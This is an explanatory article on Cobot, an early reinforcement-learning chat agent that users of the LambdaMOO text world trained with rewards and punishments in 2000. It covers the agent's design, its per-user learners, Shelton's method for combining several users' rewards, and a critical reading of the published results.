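# Cobot: a chat agent trained by its users' rewards and punishments

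## LambdaMOO and Cobot before it learned from rewards

Cobot was a software agent, a program that acts on its own, in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. A group at AT&T Labs in New Jersey installed it there in September 1999. Charles Isbell, Michael Kearns, Dave Kormann, Satinder Singh and Peter Stone built the first version, which kept counts of how users treated one another and could converse in a limited way. In May 2000, Isbell, Kearns, Singh and Stone, with Christian Shelton, added reinforcement learning (RL), a method by which a program learns through trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Over five months, 254 users rewarded or punished Cobot for its actions, and it changed its behavior in response.

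That training is the main reason researchers still cite Cobot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the early methods that learned directly from human rewards, well before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became a standard way to train large language models. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Isbell's group with the first agent to learn from both reward and punishment in an online text world.

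*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) describes the agent before it learned from rewards. *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) presents the learning algorithm. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports the five months of training. It was submitted in October 2000, days after the end of the logs it analyzes, and *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2002) is a later version for a machine-learning audience. *CobotDS* (Kearns, Isbell and colleagues, 2002) describes how Cobot was then connected to the telephone, so that users away from a computer could call and hear what was going on. The last and fullest account is a journal article with the same title as the first paper, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006).

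### LambdaMOO

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research center in California. It is a MUD, or multi-user dungeon, a shared, text-only world descended from online role-playing games. "MOO" stands for "MUD, object-oriented", after the programming language that users build things with. The world is a mansion with many connected rooms. Users who enter a room read a description of it and then see what the people there say and do, which is hidden from people elsewhere in the house.

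Users made the rooms and most of what is in them. In late 2000, the database held 118,154 objects and 4,836 active accounts. The objects included elevators, a meter on which people registered their birthdays, and the Cockatoo, a bird that occasionally repeated something it had overheard.

People in LambdaMOO talk and also use verbs, which are commands that perform an action. Kearns gave an example in an article carried by the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2000). When he types "hug Kim", Kim reads that Michael hugs her, and everyone else in the room reads that Michael hugs Kim. Users usually show sympathy or approval, or the lack of it, through verbs. Isbell and colleagues print an exchange in which a user called Buster announces that paper deadlines are overwhelming him and begins to tear out his hair, one strand at a time. HFh, Isbell's character, comforts him by typing "comfort buster" and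 reminds him that the mighty oak was once a nut like him. Buster thanks him and uses another verb to show that he feels better. A user, not LambdaMOO's programmers, wrote "comfort" and made it public. Most verbs were added this way, so the available verbs changed from week to week.

A verb's meaning could depend on who used it. To "zap" someone is to rub one's feet across the carpet and give that person a static shock. Some users meant this as a friendly greeting, something like a playful punch, and others as a sign of extreme displeasure.

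Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a central room next to the Linen Closet, where guests tend to appear, so it met both regulars and newcomers. The room usually held between five and twenty users and was never quiet for long. Over about a year, Cobot counted 2.9 million events there, an average of one every ten or eleven seconds.

Users of the Living Room were already familiar with programs, which they called puppets. They had an automated bartender, a simple chat program called Dudley, and an object that built a statistical model of whatever people in the room were saying. Isbell's group at AT&T regarded Julia, a program that had run in a different MUD, as Cobot's closest ancestor. Leonard Foner, who studied Julia, recalls in *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* that he took up MUDs partly to meet it. Foner thought people accept an agent more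 readily if it offers them information they want, and the group designed Cobot accordingly.

### Counting who did what to whom

At first Cobot sat in the Living Room and answered one or two questions about why it was there. Its makers compared it to a piece of furniture. Meanwhile, it counted the verbs each user performed and the verbs others performed on that user. It also recorded who used each verb and on whom, and counted the verbs each pair of users performed on each other.

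To compare two people, Cobot treated each one's verb counts as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per verb, and took the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if two people use the verbs in the same proportions, even if one of them is far more active, and 0 if they have no verb in common. When HFh asked how he related to Buster, Cobot reported that plain directed speech made up 62% of their interactions, pokes 7% and hugs 3%. Buster ranked fourteenth on HFh's list of playmates, the people he interacted with most, while HFh ranked first on Buster's. Their similarity was 95.9%, but only 58.3% when Cobot left out the common speech verbs. The first figure would be high for almost any pair, because most people mostly talk.

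After a month of counting, the team let users ask Cobot about these records. A user could ask "who loves me" to learn whom she interacted with most, or "who acts like me" to find users with similar habits. The share of events in the Living Room directed at Cobot immediately rose from about 3 per 1,000 to over 50 per 1,000, more than double that of the next most popular resident. In 2006, Isbell and colleagues published a map of the community with links from each user to the users he or she interacted with most. Cobot had 288 incoming links, and HFh, in second place, had 151.

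These figures measure attention, which is not quite the same as popularity, since a kick counts as an interaction just as a hug does. The Cockatoo also drew interactions at a steady rate, mostly from people using its "gag" verb to silence it. Cobot recorded only what happened in its presence, which must have helped its own standing in the map. HFh's share of the traffic jumped when Cobot's did, because Isbell was explaining the new features. Still, none of this easily explains a rise from 3 to 50, and although Cobot's curve leveled off after each new feature, it stayed above its previous level.

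Cobot's statistics affected how some users treated each other. A user called Gabaldon learned that Sparklebug was seventh on his list of playmates but he was only nineteenth on hers. He told her that he couldn't play with her so much anymore, and cried at her. Spitboy began asking Cobot who was like him and starting conversations with anyone it named. Others competed to be the "most hugged" or to climb Cobot's own list of playmates. "I've worked SO hard to beat HFh!" announced Sparklebug, who was at the top of that list. The team liked this competition and added relative rankings to encourage it. But because Cobot's list ranked people by how much they interacted with it, anyone competing for a place had a reason to hug Cobot that had nothing to do with what it had just done. This matters because the team later treated a hug as a sign of approval.

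### Conversation

Users soon began to hug, kick and pounce on Cobot, and the team gave it several replies to each such verb, from which it picked at random. At first it handled speech the same way, with canned answers to common phrases. This worked for a while, but then the regulars began to recognize the answers and ask for better ones.

The team next had Cobot reply with sentences from a few long documents. If a remark addressed to it was not a request for statistics, the program compared the remark's words with those in every sentence of the documents, ignoring words below a minimum length, and weighted each sentence according to the number of matches. Then, with a large fixed probability, it picked a sentence at random, favoring those with higher weights, and said it aloud. If nothing matched, it used the canned answers.

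The first document was the manifesto against industrial society by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Later ones included the scripts of *Planet of the Apes* and *The Big Lebowski*. Cobot lectured a user called DragonBoi about the mass of the people and the industrial elite, and DragonBoi complained to HFh that the bot was turning into a communist. Cobot did not remember a conversation from one remark to the next. Isbell and colleagues admit that most of what it said was a non sequitur, though users seemed to forget those remarks and remember the ones that fit.

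Cobot could also use its records to imitate people, a refinement that only the 2006 article describes. When a user hugged it, it looked up how other people had reacted to that user's hugs and did the same. If it had no such record, it went by how people had responded to users whom others treated similarly. It therefore needed no definition of "hug", and it could distinguish a friendly zap from a hostile one by how people had responded to the zapper or to similar users.

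Cobot was reactive, in that it almost always acted in response to a user. The team made a few exceptions for people who dealt with Cobot often, and had it greet them when they appeared, although the later papers say that it never initiated interaction. It once greeted a user called Ratman, who took it over his knee and spanked it.

### Complaints and controls

Isbell had expected some resistance. He spent several months in LambdaMOO as an ordinary user, making friends and learning the etiquette, and suggested the idea of something like Cobot before the team brought it in. Even so, some residents objected. A few raised questions about privacy early on, sometimes as a joke and sometimes not. The regulars knew the Living Room was a public place, but they did not want anyone recording them for unfriendly purposes, and most would not tell a casual acquaintance who they were in real life.

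The more common complaint was about spam, which in LambdaMOO means text that clutters everyone's screen. Cobot produced some itself and tempted people to produce more by querying it aloud and doing things to affect its rankings. Some residents felt that it had permanently changed the Living Room. Some female characters said that more young males were hanging around because of it. Cobot's developers doubted that anyone could separate its influence from other causes, or even be sure that the change was real.

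The team answered with a series of controls:

- Cobot noted only events in its presence and did not repeat them word for word. A user could generally ask only about herself, and Cobot whispered the answer to her unless she asked for it aloud.
- An opt-out verb removed a user from Cobot's statistical models. Cobot still responded if that user spoke to it.
- A "silence" verb stopped Cobot from speaking aloud, to anyone, for a random length of time. It could still whisper.
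- Cobot's owners, and certain regulars whom they had named, could order it to ignore a particular player.

Isbell and colleagues call these policies "the minimum necessary", even though this version of Cobot rarely spoke unless someone spoke to it. A version that volunteered remarks would wear out users' patience faster, and one irritated user could silence it for the whole room. The team therefore let the learning version act on its own initiative only every few minutes on average, which limited the annoyance but also gave it few chances to learn what people liked.

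### Why the team turned to learning

The group wanted Cobot to act unprompted, a plan their first paper already mentions. Cobot might decide when to join a conversation, hug or comfort someone, or introduce two similar people who rarely interacted. It was supposed to do this without making anyone angry.

Isbell and colleagues could have written rules for when Cobot should speak. They argued in 2000 that such rules would be inaccurate, because nobody can anticipate when a given remark will suit a room like this one, and that they would soon become outdated as tastes changed. They did not test this with a rule-based Cobot, but they had seen regulars tire of the canned replies and knew of many objects in LambdaMOO that had delighted people at first and irritated them later. Imitation did not solve the problem either, because Cobot could learn from it how to answer a hug but not when to speak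 up.

With RL, users' reactions could shape Cobot's behavior. Researchers usually describe an RL problem as a Markov decision process. The *state* is the description of the current situation on which the agent bases its choice. In the Living Room, for example, six people might be present, two of them old friends, and nobody might have spoken for three minutes. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as proposing a topic or keeping quiet; Cobot would have nine to choose from. The *reward* is a number the agent receives afterwards, which is positive if a user approves, negative if a user punishes the agent, and zero if nobody responds. The room then enters a new state, partly because of the agent's action and partly because of other events, such as someone walking in.

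A *policy* is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. In the quiet room, it might give staying silent a probability of 0.7 and starting a new topic 0.3. The agent tries to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over some stretch of time, which may not be the policy that earns the most at the next step. The *value function*, usually written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on.

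Suppose a joke would earn a reward of 1 at once and nothing later. Introducing two strangers would earn nothing at once, but it would start a conversation in which the agent's later remarks earn 3 in all. The introduction has the higher value, 3 against 1, even though the joke has the higher immediate reward. The agent does not know these numbers at the start. Most RL algorithms estimate them from experience and then choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for more valuable ones, so that the agent still tries the others occasionally.

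The Living Room fits this scheme badly in at least two ways. First, "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, but people remember earlier events, and a joke they heard an hour ago is less funny when repeated. Cobot's developers regarded such violations as inevitable. Second, earlier applications of RL to human users, such as spoken dialogue systems, dealt with one person at a time. Cobot would have between five and twenty people in the room, any of whom could reward it, and what pleased one of them might well annoy another.

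## How Cobot turned users' feedback into behavior

Every few minutes, on average, Cobot took one of nine possible actions. To choose one, it computed a list of numbers describing the situation for each user in the room and used these lists to give each action a probability. It then picked an action at random according to those probabilities. Until its next action was due, it collected any rewards and punishments users gave it. It then credited all of them to the action it had just taken and adjusted its estimates of what those users liked.

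The older program kept running, so Cobot still answered questions about its statistics and hugged people back. Isbell and colleagues thought that Cobot was accepted largely because of these functions, and that the learning experiment perhaps needed them. Before the launch on May 10, 2000, they tested the new software on a separate agent in a private room with a few friendly users. There they tuned the learning algorithm and decided how often the agent would speak unprompted.

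### The nine actions

The team chose actions that resembled what people in LambdaMOO already did, which was mostly conversation, word play and acting out emotions:

- **Silence (one action).** Cobot did nothing until its next turn, so it could learn to keep quiet.
- **Topic starters (four).** Cobot declared that it wanted to discuss sports, or politics, or it spoke a sentence from the sports section or the political section of the online *Boston Globe*.
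- **Roll calls (two).** A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game. Someone who is sick of hearing about Monica Lewinsky announces "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot started one by lifting a phrase from something a user had recently said. Lifting a noun was one action and lifting a verb phrase another.
- **Social commentary (one).** Cobot remarked on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet", going by its own recent statistics.
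- **Introductions (one).** Cobot introduced two users it had never seen interact. As Isbell and colleagues noted in 2006, this action was not always available, because it needed such a pair.

Many of these actions could produce different text each time, because they drew on recent conversation or the day's newspaper, but the learner recorded only which of the nine actions Cobot had taken. A user who rewarded Cobot for a funny roll call taught it to start roll calls more often, but not to make them funnier. Social comments as different as "It sure is quiet" and "Everyone here is friendly" also counted as one action.

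### Rewards, punishments and hugs

The team added two verbs, "reward" and "punish", which anyone could use on Cobot at any time to give explicit feedback. "Reward" produced a positive number and "punish" a negative one. The team also counted some ordinary verbs as implicit feedback, with hugs among the rewards and spanks among the punishments. Users already treated Cobot this way, and the team wanted training to fit the room's habits. An implicit signal was worth only a fraction of a point, less than an explicit one. If a user rewarded the same action several times, Cobot summed the signals.

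Cobot credited each reward or punishment to its most recent action. Suppose Cobot proposes sports at 9:00. One user types the reward verb at 9:02, another hugs Cobot at 9:03, and Cobot picks its next action at 9:04. The sports proposal gets both signals, a full reward from the first user and a smaller one from the second. The learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier states and actions, as RL algorithms normally do, because an earlier action may have set up the later success.

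This rule credited the wrong action whenever someone was responding to the older, reactive part of Cobot. Nothing on the screen marked which actions came from the learner. Some users could tell easily, but others occasionally rewarded or punished Cobot for a reply the learner had not produced. Isbell and colleagues treated such signals as noise. They do not discuss the odd case in which the action awaiting credit was silence, one of the learner's nine actions. If the learner chose silence and Cobot then amused someone with a line from *Planet of the Apes*, a hug for that line counted as a reward for keeping quiet.

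### The state and the weights

Cobot computed a separate state for each user. It consisted of these features:

| Feature group | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Social summary | Four numbers: how fast the user was producing events; how fast others were directing events at the user; the share of the other people present who were among the user's ten main playmates; and the share who had the user among theirs |
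| Mood | Recent use of eight groups of common verbs. "Grin" and "smile" were in one group, because their use rose and fell together |
| Rates | How fast the people present, and Cobot itself, were producing events |
| Room | Which room Cobot was in |
| Roll call | Whether Cobot had already used its stored roll-call phrase; whether anyone had held a roll call since Cobot's last one; whether anyone had held one since Cobot last picked up a new phrase |
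| Bias | Always 1 |

Most of these features describe how busy and how friendly the room was, and none describes what people were talking about. Cobot could therefore learn that someone disliked topic starters in a busy room, but not that she disliked them in the middle of an argument. Isbell and colleagues wrote that a good state should also reflect users' experience with LambdaMOO, but their list includes no such feature.

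Many of the features were real numbers, so a user's state could take infinitely many values and Cobot could not keep a table with one row per state. It used a linear policy instead. For every feature f and every action a it stored one number, a weight w(f, a), and it scored each action by multiplying the features by their weights and adding up:

score(a) = Σ_f w(f, a) · x(f)

Here x(f) is the current value of feature f. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was high, and a negative weight made it less likely. The bias feature was always 1, so its weights captured what a user liked regardless of the situation, and the other weights raised or lowered these preferences.

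Isbell and colleagues do not print the formula that turned scores into probabilities. The usual one is

probability(a) = exp(score(a)) / Σ_b exp(score(b))

where the sum runs over all nine actions. With this formula, an action with a score of 2 would have a probability of 48% if the other eight had scores of 0. All the weights started at 0, which makes every action equally likely, at 1/9 or 11% each.

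Even without the room and the rates, the features consist of sixteen numbers. With nine actions, that makes 144 weights for each user, but Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month from all users combined.

### A separate learner for each user

Cobot had a separate reinforcement learner for each user, about 250 in all, rather than one learner trained on everyone's rewards. Each learner changed only in response to its own user's feedback. When Cobot had to act, it combined the policies of the users who were in the room.

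One of Isbell and colleagues' three reasons for using a separate learner for each user was that people have different tastes, so Cobot had to know who was there. A single learner with features such as "Buster is present" could have learned this too, but it would have had to discover from scratch that these features mattered more than all the others, whereas separate learners had that knowledge built in.

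Data were also scarce, and learning had to be fast, because users who saw no effect from their training would soon stop giving it. A feature for the presence or absence of each of 250 users would have multiplied the number of possible states by 2^250. Isbell and colleagues cite the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth of the number of states with the number of features. This argument applies mainly to a learner that keeps a table. In a linear policy, 250 more features add only 2,250 weights, far fewer than 250 separate learners need. Separate learners more likely sped up learning by preventing one user's training from undoing another's. However, Cobot could not carry anything over from one person to the next, so it started from nothing with every newcomer, even if the regulars had all taught it the same thing.

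Finally, the team correctly expected that a few users would do a disproportionate amount of the training. If Cobot had used a single learner, those users would have determined its behavior for everyone. With a separate learner for each user, a thousand rewards from one person could make Cobot's estimate of that person's preferences very certain, without giving that person more influence over its decisions when others were present.

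### Combining people whose rewards are not comparable

The policies still have to be combined. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton gives the example of a home entertainment system that detects who is in the room and picks a television program for them. If its reward is the number of people paying attention, a reward of 2 does not reveal which two people are watching. If residents instead reward the system with a dial, one of them may habitually turn it twice as high as another, which should not give him twice the control. Citing the experience with Cobot, Shelton adds that users who know they are training a system will try all kinds of strategies to steer it.

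Shelton's solution starts with votes. The agent gives every user who is present the same total vote, which it can spread over states and actions on that user's behalf. Let α_s(x) be the part of user s's vote that goes to state x, and v_s(x, a) the part of this that goes to action a. For each user the α's add up to 1 over all states, and in each state the v's add up to 1 over all actions. The policy is the weighted average of the votes:

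π(x, a) = Σ_s α_s(x) v_s(x, a) / Σ_s α_s(x)

This limits anyone's influence, but Shelton shows with a small example that an agent should not simply learn the votes and store them. The example has one state, two actions and two users. S1 wants only action 1, and S2 wants an even mix of both. The agent learns the vote (1, 0) for S1. S2 then keeps rewarding action 2 until the agent has learned the vote (0, 1) for S2, because this brings the average to (0.5, 0.5), the mix S2 wants. If S1 then leaves the room, S2's stored vote has nothing left to offset, and the agent takes action 2 every time, which S2 never wanted. This would happen constantly in a room like LambdaMOO's, where people come and go all day.

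The agent should therefore store what each user prefers, and work out the votes afresh whenever the company changes. Shelton models a user's return, the average reward that user gives per time step, by how far the agent's policy π lies from the policy the user would like best, p_s:

R_s = b_s − k_s Σ_x β_s(x) Σ_a p_s(x, a) log[ p_s(x, a) / π(x, a) ]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if the agent does exactly what the user prefers in state x, and grows as the agent's behavior moves away from that preference. β_s(x) is how much the user cares about state x, and these weights add up to 1 over all states. The constants k_s (which cannot be negative) and b_s scale and shift the result to fit the numbers the user gives. The minus sign makes the return highest at the user's preferred policy, which is consistent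 with Shelton's next step, where maximizing the return means minimizing the divergence.

The agent estimates these quantities by trying different policies, recording each user's average reward under each one, and fitting the model by least squares. The fit is easy because the modeled return is linear in the logarithms of the agent's action probabilities. If a user doubles all her rewards, k_s doubles but p_s and β_s stay the same, and she gains no influence because the votes depend only on p_s and β_s. Shelton wanted the method to withstand any distortion that preserves the order of a user's preferences, but strictly the model cancels only the effects of scaling her rewards or adding a constant to them.

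The agent then sets the votes at a Nash equilibrium, where no user could gain by changing only their own vote. It starts with votes that match each user's true preferences. It then computes each user's best vote given the others' votes, replaces all the votes at once, and repeats this until they settle. If the changes start to grow, it moves the votes only halfway to their new values.

In the two-user example, the best vote for S2 is twice S2's preferred policy minus S1's vote, or 2 × (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). For S1 the same rule gives 2 × (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1), which the agent sets to (1, 0) because votes cannot be negative. Neither vote changes after that, and the policy is (0.5, 0.5) as before. But when S1 leaves, the agent recomputes S2's vote from S2's stored preference, gets (0.5, 0.5), and keeps the even mix.

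S2 gets everything it wants here, while S1 gets its action only half the time. Shelton says the problem determines whether this is the right outcome. In his view, the equilibrium's advantage is that no user can do better by giving false rewards, because the agent already exaggerates on each user's behalf as much as would help.

### Two simulations

Shelton tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, an agent moves along a row of states and can leave through a one-way door at either end, but must then return to the middle by a lower path. One user rewards it for passing through the left door and the other for passing through the right. The agent learned to pick a direction at random in the middle state and then complete that loop quickly. In this solution, both users put most of their vote on the middle state, because it is the only state that matters to both and they disagree there.

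Simpler methods do badly on this problem. An agent that adds the two rewards together can circle the left loop forever and never serve the second user. An agent that learns each user's ideal policy and averages the two does no better. The two policies move in opposite directions in nearly every state of the row, so the averaged policy goes left or right with equal probability and the agent wanders around the middle.

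In the other simulation, an agent picks up cargo at one place and can deliver it to three others, each of which has a user who rewards deliveries there. The agent cannot observe whether it is carrying cargo, so each user's ideal is for it to move at random between the loading place and that user's own. The algorithm settled on a policy of visiting all four places about equally often. When Shelton removed one user, the policy changed at once without new learning, which was the ability he wanted.

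This solution is not good for the users, though Shelton does not remark on it. A delivery requires a trip to the loading place and then one to the user's place. If the agent visits all four places equally often, each user gets a delivery on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the trips. A plain average of the three ideal policies would send the agent to the loading place half the time and to each user a sixth of the time, so each would get a delivery on 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 of the trips, a third more. At the equilibrium, each user votes mainly for his or her own delivery, so loading, which benefits all three, gets too little weight. Averaging therefore works better than Shelton's method in this problem, although it fails in his other one.

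Other researchers have since tried different rules for the same kind of problem. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia argue for methods from social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

### How Cobot actually combined policies

It is not clear how much of this ran in LambdaMOO. Isbell and colleagues describe Cobot's learning algorithm as a variant of a policy-gradient method that Richard Sutton, Satinder Singh and two others had published in 1999. Such a method adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. Isbell and colleagues also say that Cobot chose its actions from a "mixture" of the policies of the users present, and they refer readers to Shelton's paper for the details of both learning and mixing.

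That paper contains no policy-gradient learner. Its method fits returns by least squares and then computes votes, and it assumes that the agent observes one of a limited number of separate states, whereas Cobot's features were mostly real numbers. The method also needs a lot of experience. Shelton ran the cargo problem for 60,000 steps, although the agent has a real choice in only one state, with four actions. Shelton also warns, in the one-way-door problem, against a plain average of the users' ideal policies, which he calls a mixture.

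The difference could have mattered in the Living Room if, for example, five people were there and one had trained Cobot to choose roll calls 80% of the time, split evenly between the two kinds. The other four, having given no feedback, would still have uniform policies, which choose roll calls 22% of the time. A plain average would give roll calls a probability of 34%. If Cobot treated the uniform policies as genuine preferences and computed Shelton's equilibrium, the four would vote against roll calls until their probability was back at 22%, and the trainer's feedback would have no effect while those four were in the room. Shelton's votes don't reflect how strongly users hold their preferences, so people who hardly care can cancel out someone who does. Isbell and colleagues do not say whether the mixture included people who had never trained Cobot.

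They also leave out the exact value of a hug or a spank, the full list of verbs that counted as feedback, the learning rate, and how much credit earlier actions received. In his doctoral thesis a year later, *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives*, Shelton (2001) took a different approach to balancing goals. He used data gathered under some policies to estimate how well others would do, which suits cases where data are scarce, but he applied this method to electronic market-making.

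## What Cobot learned and why the feedback was hard to use

The learning version of Cobot ran in public from May 10 to October 10, 2000. In those 153 days it took 63,123 RL actions, a little over 400 a day. These were the actions the learner chose, including staying silent. Isbell and colleagues counted 3,171 reward events, meaning RL actions for which at least one user rewarded or punished Cobot. In total, 254 users gave feedback, and they rewarded or punished about 5% of the actions, or about 21 a day.

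The 5% is only a rough guide to how often people responded to the learner's actions. The 63,123 actions include those Cobot took in its home, a room where it was usually alone and acted even more often than in the Living Room. On the other hand, some of the 3,171 events were responses to Cobot's older, reactive behavior.

### A few dedicated trainers

Most users tried the new verbs a few times and stopped. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 feedback events or fewer, while 15 gave 50 or more. Isbell and colleagues call the users who put real effort into training Cobot its "parents", and they single out User M, who gave 594 events, and User S, who gave 69. M responded to almost a fifth of all the actions that got any feedback. The 15 most active users must have given at least 1,313 events in total.

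For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to uniform, with each of the nine actions at about 11%. This is unsurprising, since twenty events spread over nine actions is about two per action, and many users gave far fewer than twenty. Isbell and colleagues add that these users may not have had strong or consistent preferences. It is impossible to tell from the data whether a user had no preferences or gave too little feedback to reveal them. Because every policy started out uniform, there is little sign that training by most of the 254 users had any effect.

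### Users M and S

For M and S, the policies moved well away from uniform. The papers measure how far with *entropy*, which describes how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a)

If Cobot always took the same action, H would be 0. H is highest when all nine actions are equally likely, at ln 9, or about 2.2. The value e^H is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable, which is 9 for the uniform policy.

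Cobot's policy for S had an entropy of 1.93, about the same as choosing evenly among seven actions. It gave social commentary a probability of 0.38. If the other eight actions had shared the remaining 0.62 evenly, the entropy would have been 1.95, so Cobot had learned that S preferred social commentary but almost nothing about how S ranked the other actions.

M's policy gave roll calls a probability of 0.99 and had an entropy of 0.03, equivalent to barely more than one option. Cobot had two roll-call actions, and an even split between them would have given an entropy of at least 0.74. For the entropy to round to 0.03, a single action must have had a probability of at least 0.994, so nearly all the weight was on one kind of roll call. M may have liked that kind and not the other. Or the learner may have settled early on the kind M happened to reward first, since an action with almost no probability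 gets few chances to be rewarded. The policies of other users in the room would have given the neglected kind some chances.

Isbell and colleagues checked these policies in two ways. First, they ranked the nine actions by the average reward the user had given each one and again by their learned probabilities, then counted the disagreements, allowing for near ties. The rankings agreed almost perfectly for M and very strongly for S. This confirms that the algorithm worked as intended, but the test is not demanding, because they checked the policy against the same rewards that had produced it. Training on the first four months and predicting the rewards of the fifth would have been more convincing.

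For the second check, Isbell and colleagues compared how often Cobot actually took each action when M was present with how often it did so over the whole five months. With M there, Cobot's behavior shifted strongly toward M's policy, and they found a significant shift for S too. When these users left, Cobot went back to a more even mix of actions.

The shift is also evidence about how Cobot combined its users' policies, which the papers leave unclear. If Cobot had computed the equilibrium that Shelton proposed and counted uniform policies as genuine preferences, a few untrained users could have canceled out M's influence. That influence was visible, so either Cobot did not work that way or M was often there with few other people.

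### Preferences that depended on the situation

M wanted roll calls no matter what was happening in the room. A few other dedicated trainers seem to have wanted different things at different times, and Isbell and colleagues looked for signs of this in the learned weights.

The papers compare each feature's nine weights with those of the bias feature, which represent what the user liked in general. In a linear policy trained by a gradient method, a reward normally changes each feature's weights in proportion to the feature's value at that moment. A feature whose value hardly changed would therefore end up with weights pointing in the same direction as the bias weights. If a feature's weights point in a different direction, the user's rewards followed a different pattern when that feature was high. The papers measure this difference as an angle and list the features where it was roughly 10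 degrees or more, leaving out those with very small weights.

| User | Feature | Angle from bias | Isbell and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Roll call (two features) | 40° | Especially disliked roll calls when there had been many, or when Cobot repeated the same one |
| O | Rates (two features) | 27–33° | Preferences varied with how busy the room was and, slightly less, with how active O was |
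| C | Roll call | 34° | Had strong preferences while other users were holding one roll call after another |
| P | Room | 22° | Followed Cobot to its home and trained it there, apparently with different preferences |
| B | Social summary | 10° | Perhaps ignored Cobot when many friends were around |

The results for O and C are plausible, since a joke that works once may not work the fifth time. The result for B is weak, because an angle of 10 degrees means that the feature pushed Cobot toward nearly the same actions as the bias did. Isbell and colleagues present their interpretation of B as speculation.

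The authors don't estimate how large an angle chance alone would produce. This matters because even the dedicated trainers gave few events relative to the number of weights. A user with 60 events had trained well over 100 weights, and a handful of unusual evenings could change some of the angles by 20 or 30 degrees. The authors say their own observations of these users fit what Cobot had learned, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

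### Why the average reward fell

Researchers usually judge an RL experiment by whether the average reward rises, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues plotted averages per action since the launch, for all users together and for M and S separately. In every case, both the total reward (rewards minus punishments) and the amount of feedback of either kind (ignoring the sign) declined.

According to the caption in the 2006 article, the plot's horizontal axis counts only actions that received feedback, but it must count every RL action, including the 95% that received none. Only 3,171 actions received feedback, while the axis runs to about 60,000. The vertical axis, which stops at 0.2, also contradicts the caption. Ignoring signs, M's feedback totaled 607.63 and S's totaled 105.93. Divided by 3,171 actions, feedback from these two users alone would bring the final average to 0.23, above the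 axis limit. Divided by all 63,123 RL actions, it contributes only 0.01. The plot's curves therefore depend heavily on how often people responded.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline, one of which is boredom. If users tire of what they once liked, as they had with many objects in LambdaMOO, Cobot has to learn preferences that keep changing, and a policy that suited users at first may no longer suit them a few months later.

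The other explanation is that satisfied users stop giving feedback. Once Cobot behaves as someone wishes, that person has no reason to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. In most RL applications, a program supplies the rewards and continues to do so after the agent has learned to behave well.

A made-up example shows how this can make the average reward, the usual measure, fall while Cobot's choices improve. Suppose a user likes only roll calls. At first Cobot chooses them 22% of the time and the user rewards half of them, so the average reward is 0.11. Later Cobot chooses them 99% of the time, but the user has lost the habit of rewarding and rewards only one in twenty. The average reward has fallen by more than half, to about 0.05, although the user gets the preferred action more than four times as often.

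The paper presents M and S as strong evidence for this second explanation, because both had clear preferences, Cobot learned them, and both then gave less feedback. But boredom would have produced much the same pattern. When M was around, Cobot strongly favored one kind of roll call, and M may have grown tired of it. If M then stopped responding, M's policy would have stayed the same, because no one else's feedback could change it. The match between M's rewards and M's policy doesn't rule this out. It is based on rewards from all five months together, so it can't show that M still liked roll calls in October.

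M and S may also have just visited less often. The papers do not say whether the curves for M and S leave out actions that Cobot took while that user was away. If the curves include those actions, fewer visits would lower the average even if M and S responded as before when they were there.

User O's feedback provides some evidence of boredom, at least over short periods. Cobot's roll-call features let it learn that O disliked repetition. But Cobot had no feature for how many weeks a user had been hearing the same kinds of remark, so it could not learn directly about the slower boredom that Isbell and colleagues had in mind.

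Users may also have become bored with the training rather than with Cobot's actions, a possibility the paper does not discuss separately. The reward and punish verbs were new in May, and as with Cobot's earlier features, many people probably tried them in the first days just to see what they did.

An early burst like that could account for much of the decline, because the plot shows a cumulative average of all feedback since the launch. Suppose feedback averaged 0.2 per action for the first 3,000 actions, which took about a week, and stayed at 0.05 after that. The cumulative average would be 0.125 after 6,000 actions and 0.058 after 60,000. It would keep falling for the whole five months, even though the rate of feedback had not changed since the first week.

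Total reward and the amount of feedback both fell, which suggests that users did not turn hostile. If they had replaced their rewards with punishments, the total would have fallen but the amount of feedback would not. The published results don't show whether the cause was satisfaction, boredom, absence or loss of interest in training. Isbell and colleagues might have been able to tell from the logs by reporting, for example, the share of feedback that was punishment each month, or how often M responded to roll calls while present in May and in September. A rising share of punishments for roll calls would have pointed to boredom.

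Whichever explanation is right, the researchers concluded that average reward was a poor measure of whether Cobot was improving, because it counted silence as zero. They had to look for success elsewhere, and found it mainly in the policies Cobot learned for a few users.

### Stray rewards, confusion and long waits

Even when users responded, their feedback was not always about the action Cobot credited. Some of it was meant for Cobot's reactive behavior, and some hugs probably came from people trying to move up its list of playmates. The papers do not estimate how common such feedback was.

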